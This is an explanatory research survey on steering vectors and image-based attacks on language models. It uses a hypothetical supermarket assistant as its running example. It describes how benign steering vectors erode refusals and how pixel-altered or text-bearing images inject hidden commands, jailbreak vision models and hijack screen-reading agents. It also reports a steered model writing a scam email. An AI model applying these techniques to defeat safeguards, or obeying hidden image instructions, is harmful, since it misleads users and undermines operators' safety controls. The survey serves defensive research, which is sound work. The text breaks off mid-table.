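Steering matched prompting for general tendencies but did much worse at imitating particular people. Bas and Novak describe steering as "a dispositional modulator rather than a propositional injector". It can change how a model tends to answer, but it doesn't supply the facts that make an answer sound like Marie Curie. Results for formatting rules were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing, for instance, but was often worse than a prompt at controlling capital letters.

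Steering also made answers less relevant, with an average score of 44 out of 100 compared with about 80 for prompts, and less coherent, with an average of 49 compared with 88. The experiment used a single layer of a small model, so a better choice of layer or a trained vector might narrow these gaps. The second row of the table raises a safety concern. Harmful tendencies are among the easiest to steer, and even vectors made for harmless purposes can interfere with a model's refusals, as *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) both report.

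More flexible vectors have a similar limit. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate prompts, and these did well compared with prompting at introducing a concept or a persona. But prompting remained better on IFEval, a test of precise instructions about an answer's form and content, because a single direction could not represent the more complex instructions.

The RePS vectors enforced rules such as leaving out telephone numbers, even under attack, but each rule needed its own trained vector, and a telephone number is one recognisable feature that a vector can steer the model away from. The supermarket's real policy would probably be more complicated. It might let the assistant say where the painkillers are and read out the label but not recommend a dose, and it might require the assistant to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. A constant vector cannot represent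 these exceptions. The constitution vectors can vary in strength with the model's state, but the experiments measured whether they made the model safer in general, not whether it followed particular clauses.

An operator can use both methods, putting the detailed policy in the system prompt and adding a vector to strengthen the general tendency to refuse. Stickland and colleagues tried a simple version of this on Llama 2. Adding a weak refusal vector to their first cautious system prompt lowered jailbreak success from 11.6% to 10.2%, and adding it to the second lowered it from 15.2% to 13.7%. Answer quality improved slightly in both cases. But the policy's details are still in the text, where a customer can dispute them. If the policy lets the assistant read out labels, someone who persuades it that a question about doses is really about labels doesn't have to overcome the vector's full push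 against medical advice.

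## Can steering weaken a model's existing safeguards?

Many steering vectors are built for purposes unrelated to safety, such as making a model more cheerful or getting answers in a fixed format. Several teams have found that these vectors can make a model easier to jailbreak, even though the examples used to build them are harmless and a user's prompt can't change them any more than it can change a defensive vector.

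### How a harmless vector can lower refusal

Suppose the supermarket wants a friendlier assistant, so its host makes a steering vector from the difference between friendly and curt replies. Friendly replies are rarely refusals, so the vector may point partly away from refusal.

Cosine similarity measures this kind of overlap. For a steering vector v and a refusal direction r,

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

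The numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the two vectors' lengths. A negative answer means v points partly away from r, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical model with only two dimensions, friendliness and refusal, the refusal direction r is (0, 1). A friendliness vector of (4, −3) has length 5, so its cosine similarity to r is −3/5, or −0.6. Adding it makes the model 4 units friendlier but lowers every refusal score by 3.

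Suppose again that the model refuses any request with a refusal score above 4. The steering vector lowers a harmful request's score from 8 to 5, so the model still refuses and the operator notices nothing. A customer then tries a jailbreak that lowers the score by another 2. The request now scores 3 and the model answers, whereas without the vector it would have scored 6 and the model would have refused.

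A steering vector might also weaken safeguards without any overlap. Safety training shapes how a model responds to the internal states that come up during training. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely puts the model into states that no prompt can produce, and the trained refusals may not carry over to those states.

### Does overlap predict the damage?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested 100 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, each steered towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For direct requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple prewritten jailbreaks, the effect ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall, depending on the trait.

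A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it affected jailbreaks. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made jailbreaks easier, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

A vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was a much better predictor of how fast attack success rose with steering strength. For the jailbreak with the clearest results, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in this rate in every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, where it explained 2%. Larger Qwen models were also more sensitive to differences in similarity. A 0.1 decrease in similarity was associated with about 4 extra percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength on Llama-2-7B,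 and 19 on Qwen2.5-32B.

### Damage without overlap

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering with random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 vectors and 100 harmful requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so these rates include only coherent replies. The increase is unexpected because random vectors should hardly overlap with refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity to any fixed direction is typically only about 0.016 above or below zero.

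The team also tested 1,000 vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable concept. These also averaged 4.6% on Llama, and 817 of them got at least one harmful request answered. The most damaging feature, which got 35 of the 100 requests answered, represented verbs that express possibility, such as "might". The 30 worst features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 to the refusal direction, so overlap with that direction can't explain their effect. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering disrupts the processing in the early and middle layers that leads to a refusal.

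If overlap were the whole explanation, reversing a vector should also reverse its effect on safety. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), by two members of the audit team, tested this by steering three models in both directions. The two Qwen models mostly fit this prediction. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, strong steering in either direction tended to make jailbreaks easier. One attack's success rate rose by 30 points with the original vectors and by 24 points with the reversed ones.

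Both mechanisms are probably at work. The largest effects came from vectors computed as differences between examples, which can overlap substantially with the refusal direction. The random vectors did less damage on average, even though they were half to three-quarters as long as a typical activation.

### Vectors for helpfulness and formatting

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that an operator might well want. The first, a compliance vector, makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a helpful reply and a refusal. The second makes the model answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. They derived it from the difference between prompts with and without a request for JSON.

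The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests. An attacking language model repeatedly rewrote each request in response to the steered model's answers. The attacker had no access to the steering vector or the steered model's activations.

| Model | Direct, no steering | Direct, JSON | Direct, compliance | Attack, no steering | Attack, JSON | Attack, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
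| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16% | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 20% | 38.5% | 71% | 79.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-7B | 3% | 15.5% | 25.5% | 71% | 90% | 93.5% |

For Llama-3-8B, the gains were small and the loss of safety was large. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 63% to 69%, but harmful requests succeeded ten times as often. In a smaller test with 50 requests on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the compliance vector raised direct success from 0% to 6% and success under attack from 62% to 84%.

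The vector against refusing predictably weakened refusals of harmful requests too. The JSON result is more surprising because the format has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the answer. A JSON answer opens with a bracket instead of the apology that usually opens a refusal, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

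The vectors also moved the model's internal states for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful requests landed on the harmless side. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is only a rough illustration.

### Refusals that hold until someone attacks

A quick check with direct harmful requests would have caught the compliance vector, but other vectors pass that check. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested five ways of making vectors to reduce over-refusal. The methods added refusals of harmful requests to the training examples, or corrected for them in some other way, to keep the vectors from weakening genuine refusals.

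The table shows results before and after steering with the simplest method, the usual difference of averages. The last column covers 25 jailbreaks, each combined with 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe replies to direct harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
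| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The vectors looked fairly safe when tested with direct requests, and steering even seemed to help on Gemma. But all five methods made jailbreaks more successful on all four models, by 5 to 30 points. The jailbreaks moved the model's internal state for a harmful request close to its states for harmless requests, which the vectors are meant to make it answer.

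Tests of general ability can miss such changes too. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which developers add a vector while fine-tuning a model and remove it afterwards. Varying the vector's strength changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.1 points, but a hallucination vector cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 61% to 22%, probably in part by undoing damage from the fine-tuning data. A sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, one measure of harm fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with another test's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

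### Removing the damaging part

If overlap causes the damage, the obvious repair is to subtract it. With the refusal direction r scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · r)r

In the supermarket example, this repair turns (4, −3) into (4, 0), which keeps the friendliness and doesn't affect refusal. In the audit's tests on real models, however, it typically reduced a vector's effect on jailbreak success by only 15% to 25%. Refusal seems to depend on more than one direction, and later layers can reintroduce the component that the repair removed. One of the five methods for reducing over-refusal uses a similar correction, and it still lowered the models' safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

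Li and Kasneci instead used optimisation to find the direction whose removal best preserves the model's refusals of harmful requests. The repaired vector must keep roughly its intended effect and must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows average attack success over three traits and seven attack settings.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
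|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. They also held up against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. The limits were essential. Removing both for one vector on Llama raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points.

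Xiong and colleagues tried to build a safer vector by extracting it from a mixture of 50 harmless requests paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, direct harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with this vector, compared with 36% with the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under attack, the success rate was 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering, so the new vector removed most of the risk that the original had added.

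A vector meant to strengthen refusal can weaken it instead. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that, at the worst layer, such a vector reduced refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 36% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. They attributed this to "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the vector causes large and erratic changes in the output. They found these directions by estimating the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the vector, then removed the vector's components along the 15 sharpest, which typically made up 1% to 5% of its squared length. Refusals rose to between 88% and 98% on Qwen and between 74% and 76% on Llama. The experiment used direct requests, so it doesn't show whether removing these components also helps against jailbreaks.

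### How much depends on strength, layer and model

Weak steering raised attack success rates far less than strong steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Kasneci's original vectors raised them by no more than 6 points in any attack setting at half strength, compared with 14 to 37 points at one and a half times full strength.

The harm also depends on the layer where the vector is added. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors did the most harm in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and much less in the late ones. Moving a vector to a late layer may not be practical, though, because the audit found the strongest refusal direction within the range of layers where steering worked best. An operator who wants a clear effect will often have to add the vector where it can also disturb refusal.

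Most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger or commercial models. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Sensitivity to overlap increased with size in the Qwen family, and when Korznikov and colleagues chose the most damaging strengths, Llama-3.1-70B complied with roughly a quarter of harmful requests while steered with random vectors.

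### Testing the model that customers will use

Korznikov and colleagues also tested a commercial steering service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B with a feature labelled "brand identity" at the service's default settings, the model wrote a scam email, preceded by a note that it wouldn't really write one.

A supermarket could easily choose that feature to give its assistant a house style. No customer could talk the model out of the style, but someone who wanted a harmful answer wouldn't need to. An old jailbreak that used to fail might now work, even if the person typing it didn't know the vector existed.

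Written instructions can have a similar side effect. Park and colleagues found that harmless personality prompts could sharply raise or lower jailbreak success. The steering studies compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with models prompted to do the same thing, so they don't show that asking for JSON in the system prompt would be safer.

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to attack the steered model before release, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or its layer. The tests should include jailbreaks, since steering can make a model much easier to jailbreak even when it still refuses direct requests. They should also cover many kinds of harm, because in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a feature that made the model comply with one category of harmful request was often little more likely than average to do so for another.

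## Can an image with no words in it carry an instruction?

Ordinary users can't install a soft prompt or a steering vector, but many of them can upload a picture, which also reaches the model as a sequence of vectors. Researchers have used this to make pictures that look normal to people but change how a model answers questions about them. Most research on attacking multimodal models has focused on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 studies, 58 of which involve images or video.

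### From pixels to embeddings

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open model, divides an image of this size into 256 squares and turns each one into a vector. Attention mixes information between the squares, so the vector for a square showing rubber can reflect that the rubber belongs to a bicycle. A small network called a connector converts these vectors to the size of word embeddings, which the language model takes as input.

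Someone who trains a soft prompt can choose the final vectors freely, while a user who supplies an image can reach only the vectors that some picture produces. This still gives the user more freedom than typing does.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the image vectors as "soft-tokens". The paper's attack also succeeded against LLaMA Adapter, which brings in visual information inside the language model instead of at its input. This is closer to how a prefix works.

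### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a particular answer. Gradient descent can then adjust all the pixels together, as it does with the numbers in a soft prompt. The final colour values have to be whole numbers, but with 256 levels the rounding makes little difference.

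A small change to a word's embedding normally gives a vector that belongs to no word, so a search over text has to swap whole tokens and test the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Search methods have improved since 2023, but *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes evaluating many combinations of tokens as a major burden.

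Changes too small to see could also add up across an image to a large effect. Suppose moving one colour value by one step shifts the log-odds of some answer by 0.0001. If all 150,528 values move one step in the direction that favours the answer, its log-odds rise by about 15, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer more likely than not. Effects in real models don't add up this neatly.

Some newer models convert images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but attackers can still alter the pixels before the conversion. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found that these changes could make a model extract different tokens, which disrupted classification, image retrieval and captioning. These tasks test recognition, so it remains unclear how well an altered image could carry an instruction.

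### Written words and invisible changes

An image can carry an instruction in two ways. The first is to show written words, which works only if the model can read them. If a supplier sends the supermarket a product photo with "recommend this brand" printed in the corner, the instruction has propositional content, so an employee can read it and object to it, and software can extract the text and check it.

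The second way is to change the photo's pixels so slightly that a person doesn't notice, without adding any words the employee could read. Researchers usually limit how far any colour value may move. Changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 are nearly invisible, while changes of up to 32 steps are easier to spot.

Words written in almost the same shade as the background fall between readable text and an image with no words. A person will probably miss them, but they are still words, and turning up the contrast would reveal them.

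### The first attacks, in 2023

Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training holds up against inputs designed to defeat it by trying to make chat models produce abusive phrases. The text attacks available at the time worked on Vicuna, an open chat model, in at most 8% of tests. Altered images worked every time on all three image-reading models they tried.

This could have meant that safety training protected models from text but not from images. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles for GPT-2 that they knew were solvable, because they had already tried huge numbers of inputs and found text that produced the target word. The better of the two text attacks solved only 11% of them. The attacks were evidently weak, so their failure was little evidence that the models could resist text attacks in general. The team conjectured that better text attacks would succeed where these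 had failed.

Later that year, *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this. On a version of LLaVA, a newer text attack got 82% of harmful requests answered, compared with 92% for images with changes of up to 8 steps. When the goal was to make the model print one exact sentence, the text attack succeeded 13.5% of the time and the image attack 99%. Pixels seem to give an attacker finer control than words, even where both can get past a refusal.

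Bailey and colleagues also tried to make an image have the same effect as a written prompt that told the model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They first tried to bring the image's embeddings close to the prompt's, but couldn't get them close enough to have much effect. They then looked for an image that led the model to the same predictions as the prompt across thousands of unrelated requests, which worked better. As with prompts and steering vectors, two inputs can have similar effects without producing the same internal state.

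The image was weaker than the written prompt, though. On 20 test questions, the model always answered in line with the prompt when it was given as text. With an image instead, it did so 85% of the time when the image could change without limit, 40% with changes of up to 32 steps, and 5% (one question) with changes of up to 8. The successful answers went beyond repeating the prompt. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber.

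The line between readable and unreadable images is also blurred. In one experiment, the team confined the changes to a square patch that could appear anywhere in the picture. Recognisable words and objects emerged in some of these patches, although the team hadn't set up the search to produce them. These images remained largely effective under added noise and compression, and the team suspected that the recognisable features were the reason.

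### Images that set the tone of an answer

Most of the 2023 images had obvious effects, such as making a model print a fixed sentence whatever the user asked. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes subtler images, which lead a model to answer the user's question about the picture, but in a tone or from a viewpoint that someone else has chosen. In one example, LLaVA's reading of a share price chart becomes favourable or unfavourable depending on the hidden changes to the image.

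Here the user is the victim, so this is a form of prompt injection. A supplier could alter a product photo so that a supermarket's assistant describes the product favorably to every customer who asks about it. Customers would get a relevant answer and have little reason to suspect the photo.

Zhang and colleagues used 15 pictures and three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They set twelve objectives for the models' answers, though the models mostly met three of them anyway (neutral tone, formal style and answering in English). ChatGPT wrote 100 questions about each picture and answered them in line with each objective. The team used 40% of these questions and answers to work out how to alter the picture, and the rest to test the altered picture. The table shows how often answers met seven of the other objectives when the user's question came with a written instruction, and when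 the picture was altered by up to 32 steps instead.

| Objective | MiniGPT-4, text | MiniGPT-4, image | LLaVA, text | LLaVA, image | InstructBLIP, text | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 61% | 44% | 68% | 41% | 36% | 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% | 33% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 18% |
| Informal style | 60% | 18% | 2% | 36% | 99% | 21% |
| Spanish | 79% | 80% | 1% | 21% | 1% | 37% |
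| Republican slant | 22% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 13% | 27% |
| Democratic slant | 15% | 38% | 37% | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Advertisement | 36% | 51% | 9% | 33% | 1% | 49% |

The other two objectives were answering in French and adding a link to a chosen website. Across all nine objectives and three models, the image did better than the written instruction in 20 of 27 cases, though most of its success rates were below 50%. One of the 20 is not evidence that the image worked, because InstructBLIP's tone was negative 26% of the time with an unaltered picture and no instruction, more often than with the altered image or the written instruction.

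Altered images sometimes worked where text instructions barely did. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when asked to in text and 21% of the time when given an altered image. MiniGPT-4 refused a written request to talk like a fictional character but complied when the request was hidden in an image's pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe images had suppressed abilities of their underlying language models, and that the altered images restored them. This fits Petrov and colleagues' finding that a prefix mostly selects among skills a model already has.

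The team tried only one plain sentence for each objective, but made the altered pictures with a search that used dozens of example answers. Optimised text might have done better, as it sometimes did against soft prompts, so the results don't rule out reaching these objectives with text. These models were also poor at following instructions, whereas a current model will answer in Spanish if asked, so the image's advantage over text may have shrunk. The experiment still shows an image producing behaviour that a direct request did not.

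Hidden words can't explain why the altered pictures worked, because the three models they worked on couldn't reliably read even black text on a white background. Zhang and colleagues also tried writing instructions in the picture in a barely visible shade, and this failed on all three models for the same reason.

The answers also stayed on topic. ChatGPT rated about 96% of them relevant to both the question and the picture, compared with 0% for images made with an earlier jailbreak method. The high relevance is surprising because, on MiniGPT-4, the embeddings of an altered picture and its original had an average cosine similarity of 0.57, barely more than the 0.54 for two unrelated pictures. The altered vectors must have kept enough information about the scene for the model to describe it.

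JPEG compression weakened the effect. On MiniGPT-4, the rate of positive answers fell from 44% to 33%, still well above the 8% for unaltered pictures in this test. The rate of negative answers fell from 33% to 7%, below the 16% for unaltered pictures. When the team confined the changes to a movable patch, as Bailey and colleagues had, the rates after compression were 39% for positive answers and 18% for negative ones, but the patch was easier to see and hid part of the picture. The original altered images also had some effect on other open models but hardly any on GPT-4o.

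Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, extended the idea to newer open models, including Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They optimised images on pairs of answers that express opposite preferences, much as RePS does for steering vectors. In their examples, one picture makes a model describe a lively city at night as miserable, and another makes a model say it would like to own gold. They also made a border that can shift the model's opinion even around pictures it wasn't designed for, so an attacker could reuse it without repeating the search for each new photo.

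### Photos that models refuse to analyse

The same mechanism can protect people. Someone with an open model can run thousands of social media photos through it and ask where each was taken or who is in it. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a tool that alters a photo before its owner posts it, so that models respond with something like "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

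The tool looks for changes of up to 8 steps that make a refusal likely across a set of sample questions. Shao and colleagues tested it on six open models and four collections of pictures. When the owner knew exactly what question the snooper would ask, the models refused 95% of the time on average. They refused 91% of the time when the owner had only similar questions, and 86% when the owner had only general questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5 never refused questions about the unaltered photos it was tested on.

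The alteration weakened as the conversation grew longer, as do other signals that work through attention. When the snooper kept repeating the same question to LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% for photos prepared with general questions, but by less than 5% for photos prepared with questions similar to the snooper's.

The snooper can also clean the photo first. Adding a small amount of random noise cut refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from over 90% to nearly zero, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on unprotected pictures from 92% to about 80%. A purification method, which adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it, brought refusals below 20% and accuracy to 82% in a single step. Retraining the model on protected photos was less effective, and refusals were still around 60% after three rounds.

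Shao and colleagues emphasise that these countermeasures have drawbacks. But someone searching thousands of photos could probably accept 80% accuracy, so the alteration isn't a reliable way for an owner to keep a secret. It is more useful as evidence of what pixels can make a model do.

### A command with an exception

A model that refuses every question about a photo might be unable to interpret it. In that case, it would be misleading to call the hidden changes an instruction, because they would only be interfering with the model's ability to process the photo. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on protected photos fell to about 3%, which is consistent with interference, but a model that refuses to answer would score poorly even if it could interpret the photos.

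Shao and colleagues' results with unrelated questions are more informative, because a smudged photo shouldn't stop a model from answering a question that doesn't require the photo. The team showed the models a protected photo and asked general knowledge questions, such as what is likely to follow from ignorance of rules. The models refused 84% to 94% of these too, depending on how the team had prepared the photo.

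Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, went further and gave the hidden command an exception. Their altered photos are meant to block questions about private matters, such as a person's age or a credit card number, but not ordinary questions. The team used 200 photos, wrote 240 private questions covering 24 kinds of personal information, from passports to medical conditions, and selected 190 ordinary questions of similar length and style. They worked out the changes to the photos using only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones, then tested with all of them.

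On BLIP-2, an open model, the altered photos made the answer "unknown" for 93% of the private questions. For 92% of the ordinary questions, the answer stayed almost the same as for the original photo. An earlier method that treated both kinds of question alike blocked 91% of the private ones but preserved only 55% of the ordinary answers. So the model could still use the photo's content, and the hidden command's effect depended on the user's question.

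The effect partly survived image processing. After blurring, added noise, a change in brightness or a reduction in the number of colours, the photos still blocked 80% to 82% of private questions. Rotation reduced this to 62%. In each case, about 80% of the ordinary answers stayed the same. These photos seem more robust than ImageProtector's, but Bai and colleagues used a different model and allowed changes of up to 16 steps, twice as many as ImageProtector. Their photos worked much less well on models they weren't designed for.

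Some commands were also much easier to hide than others. When the team changed the required answer from "unknown" to "I am sorry", the photos blocked 98.5% of private questions, but they blocked only 35.5% when the answer was "metaphor". The length and meaning of the answer didn't explain the difference, so someone designing such an image may need trial and error to learn what it can make a model say.

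A model may be able to put into words the meaning of a signal that people can't read. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that a soft prompt trained on a simple arithmetic task made no sense to the model on its own. When the query kept the soft prompt's training context, the model could often describe the task exactly. If this also works for altered images, a defender might be able to ask a model what instruction a suspicious photo carries. But the paper also reports that soft prompts for locating objects in pictures were harder to explain, because they kept the model focused on that task even when it was asked about the soft prompt itself. A hidden command to refuse every question could defeat this kind of inspection in the same way.

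Images therefore carried commands without any readable text, including one command that applied only to certain questions. These commands are harder to notice than written ones, because neither a customer nor a filter that looks for hostile text will find any words in the photo.

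## How well do current models resist hostile images?

Researchers made most of the altered pictures described so far using small open models, whose weights they could inspect. A supermarket is more likely to rent a large commercial model, and a customer who uploads a picture to it can't see the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their 2026 models are much harder to hijack than earlier ones. But many of their figures combine hostile text with hostile images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement applies to images.

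### Why text safety training may miss pictures

In a typical vision-language model, the language model has usually learned from written examples to refuse harmful requests, while the image encoder has learned separately from pictures. Jain and colleagues explain that encoders can inherit weaknesses from this training, so pixel changes that fool an ordinary image classifier may also fool a chat model's encoder. The language model then receives vectors unlike any in its refusal training and may respond to them differently.

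Suppose a customer photographs a handwritten note that asks which painkiller to take. To follow the supermarket's rule, the model has to read the note, recognise it as a medical question, and treat it like a typed one. A model could do the first two and fail at the third.

Early studies found that adding an image changes what models refuse. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two that first appeared in 2023. *FigStep*, by Gong, Ran and colleagues, found that requests written inside a picture could get past a model's safety training. *MM-SafetyBench*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, found that models gave unsafe answers substantially more often when a request came with a relevant picture.

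OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, includes a test with forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results suggest that refusals can improve for images too, though the test covers forbidden requests in general, not images that someone has optimised to defeat the model.

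### Instructions written in photographs

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still add text to an image. In March 2026, Nagaraja and colleagues published tests of this attack on GPT-4-turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in 2023 and long since replaced. The attacker controlled the photo, saw only the model's reply, and tried to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase instead of describing the scene.

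When the words were plainly visible, the attack succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording. Three ways of blending the words into the background succeeded at most 10%, 25% and 64% of the time, and the method that hid the words most thoroughly did worst. At the smallest text size, none of 800 attempts worked, even in a bright colour. Making the words harder for a person to notice therefore also tended to make the model miss them.

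Both legibility and wording mattered. Changing the wording, with the colour and position unchanged, raised the success rate from 41% to 64%. The model was evidently responding to the meaning of the words, as it would to a typed instruction.

The 64% figure is a poor guide to how a deployed assistant would behave. The photo was the model's only input, so no user's question competed with the hidden words. Printing a phrase is also a much smaller request than sending someone's data to a stranger. Nagaraja and colleagues expect the attack to work on other models, but they tested only one. Newer models may well read faint text better, which would make hidden words easier to deliver, but developers have also trained them to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. The experiment can't show which change has the larger effect.

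### Do pictures made on one model work on another?

Any model that can read may follow instructions written in a photo. But attackers usually find wordless changes to pixels by calculating their effect on a particular model, which requires its weights. To attack a closed model, they have to test images on it repeatedly, or prepare them on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one. If such images transferred reliably, keeping a model's weights secret would offer little protection against them.

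Some transfer seems likely because many vision-language models use similar encoders, and altered pictures have long been known to transfer between image classifiers. Nagaraja and colleagues also cite a 2023 study, *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, in which Dong, Chen and colleagues used pictures prepared on other models to mislead Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

Image jailbreaks have proved hard to transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. They could make images that jailbroke the model or models used to create them, but these images rarely worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. The exceptions were very similar models, such as two versions of one model saved at different points in its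 training.

The two findings may differ because the attacks have different goals. Fooling the encoder can be enough to make a model misdescribe a picture, and encoders trained in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. To get a harmful answer, the attacker also needs the resulting vectors to stop a particular language model from refusing. Whether they do depends on how that model processes them, which can differ even between models that share an encoder.

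The altered images from Zhang and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues also worked much less well on models they weren't designed for. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists transfer from a substitute model as a typical attack on vision-language models, so the threat remains. But a wordless image that jailbreaks one open model probably poses little danger to an unrelated commercial one.

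This is less reassuring for an operator that runs an open model itself. If the supermarket downloads a popular model and retrains it lightly on its own product catalogue, an attacker can download the same original model. The attacker's model would then be closely related to the supermarket's, and Schaeffer and colleagues did find some transfer between such models.

### Agents that read the screen

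Many computer-operating agents work from screenshots, so the model receives every advert, email and web page on the screen as an image, along with any hostile instructions written there. This allows prompt injection without the attacker having to alter pixels or upload anything.

VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding test, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

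The success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, a smaller rise than independent attempts would produce. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be about 99% likely to succeed within 24 attempts. The smaller rise suggests that some situations were much harder to exploit than others, and that repeating an attack didn't help much in those. The safeguards also helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

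Later models did better on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan also runs public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one that tested agents against hostile instructions in outside material. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI institutes. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan test. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

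| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
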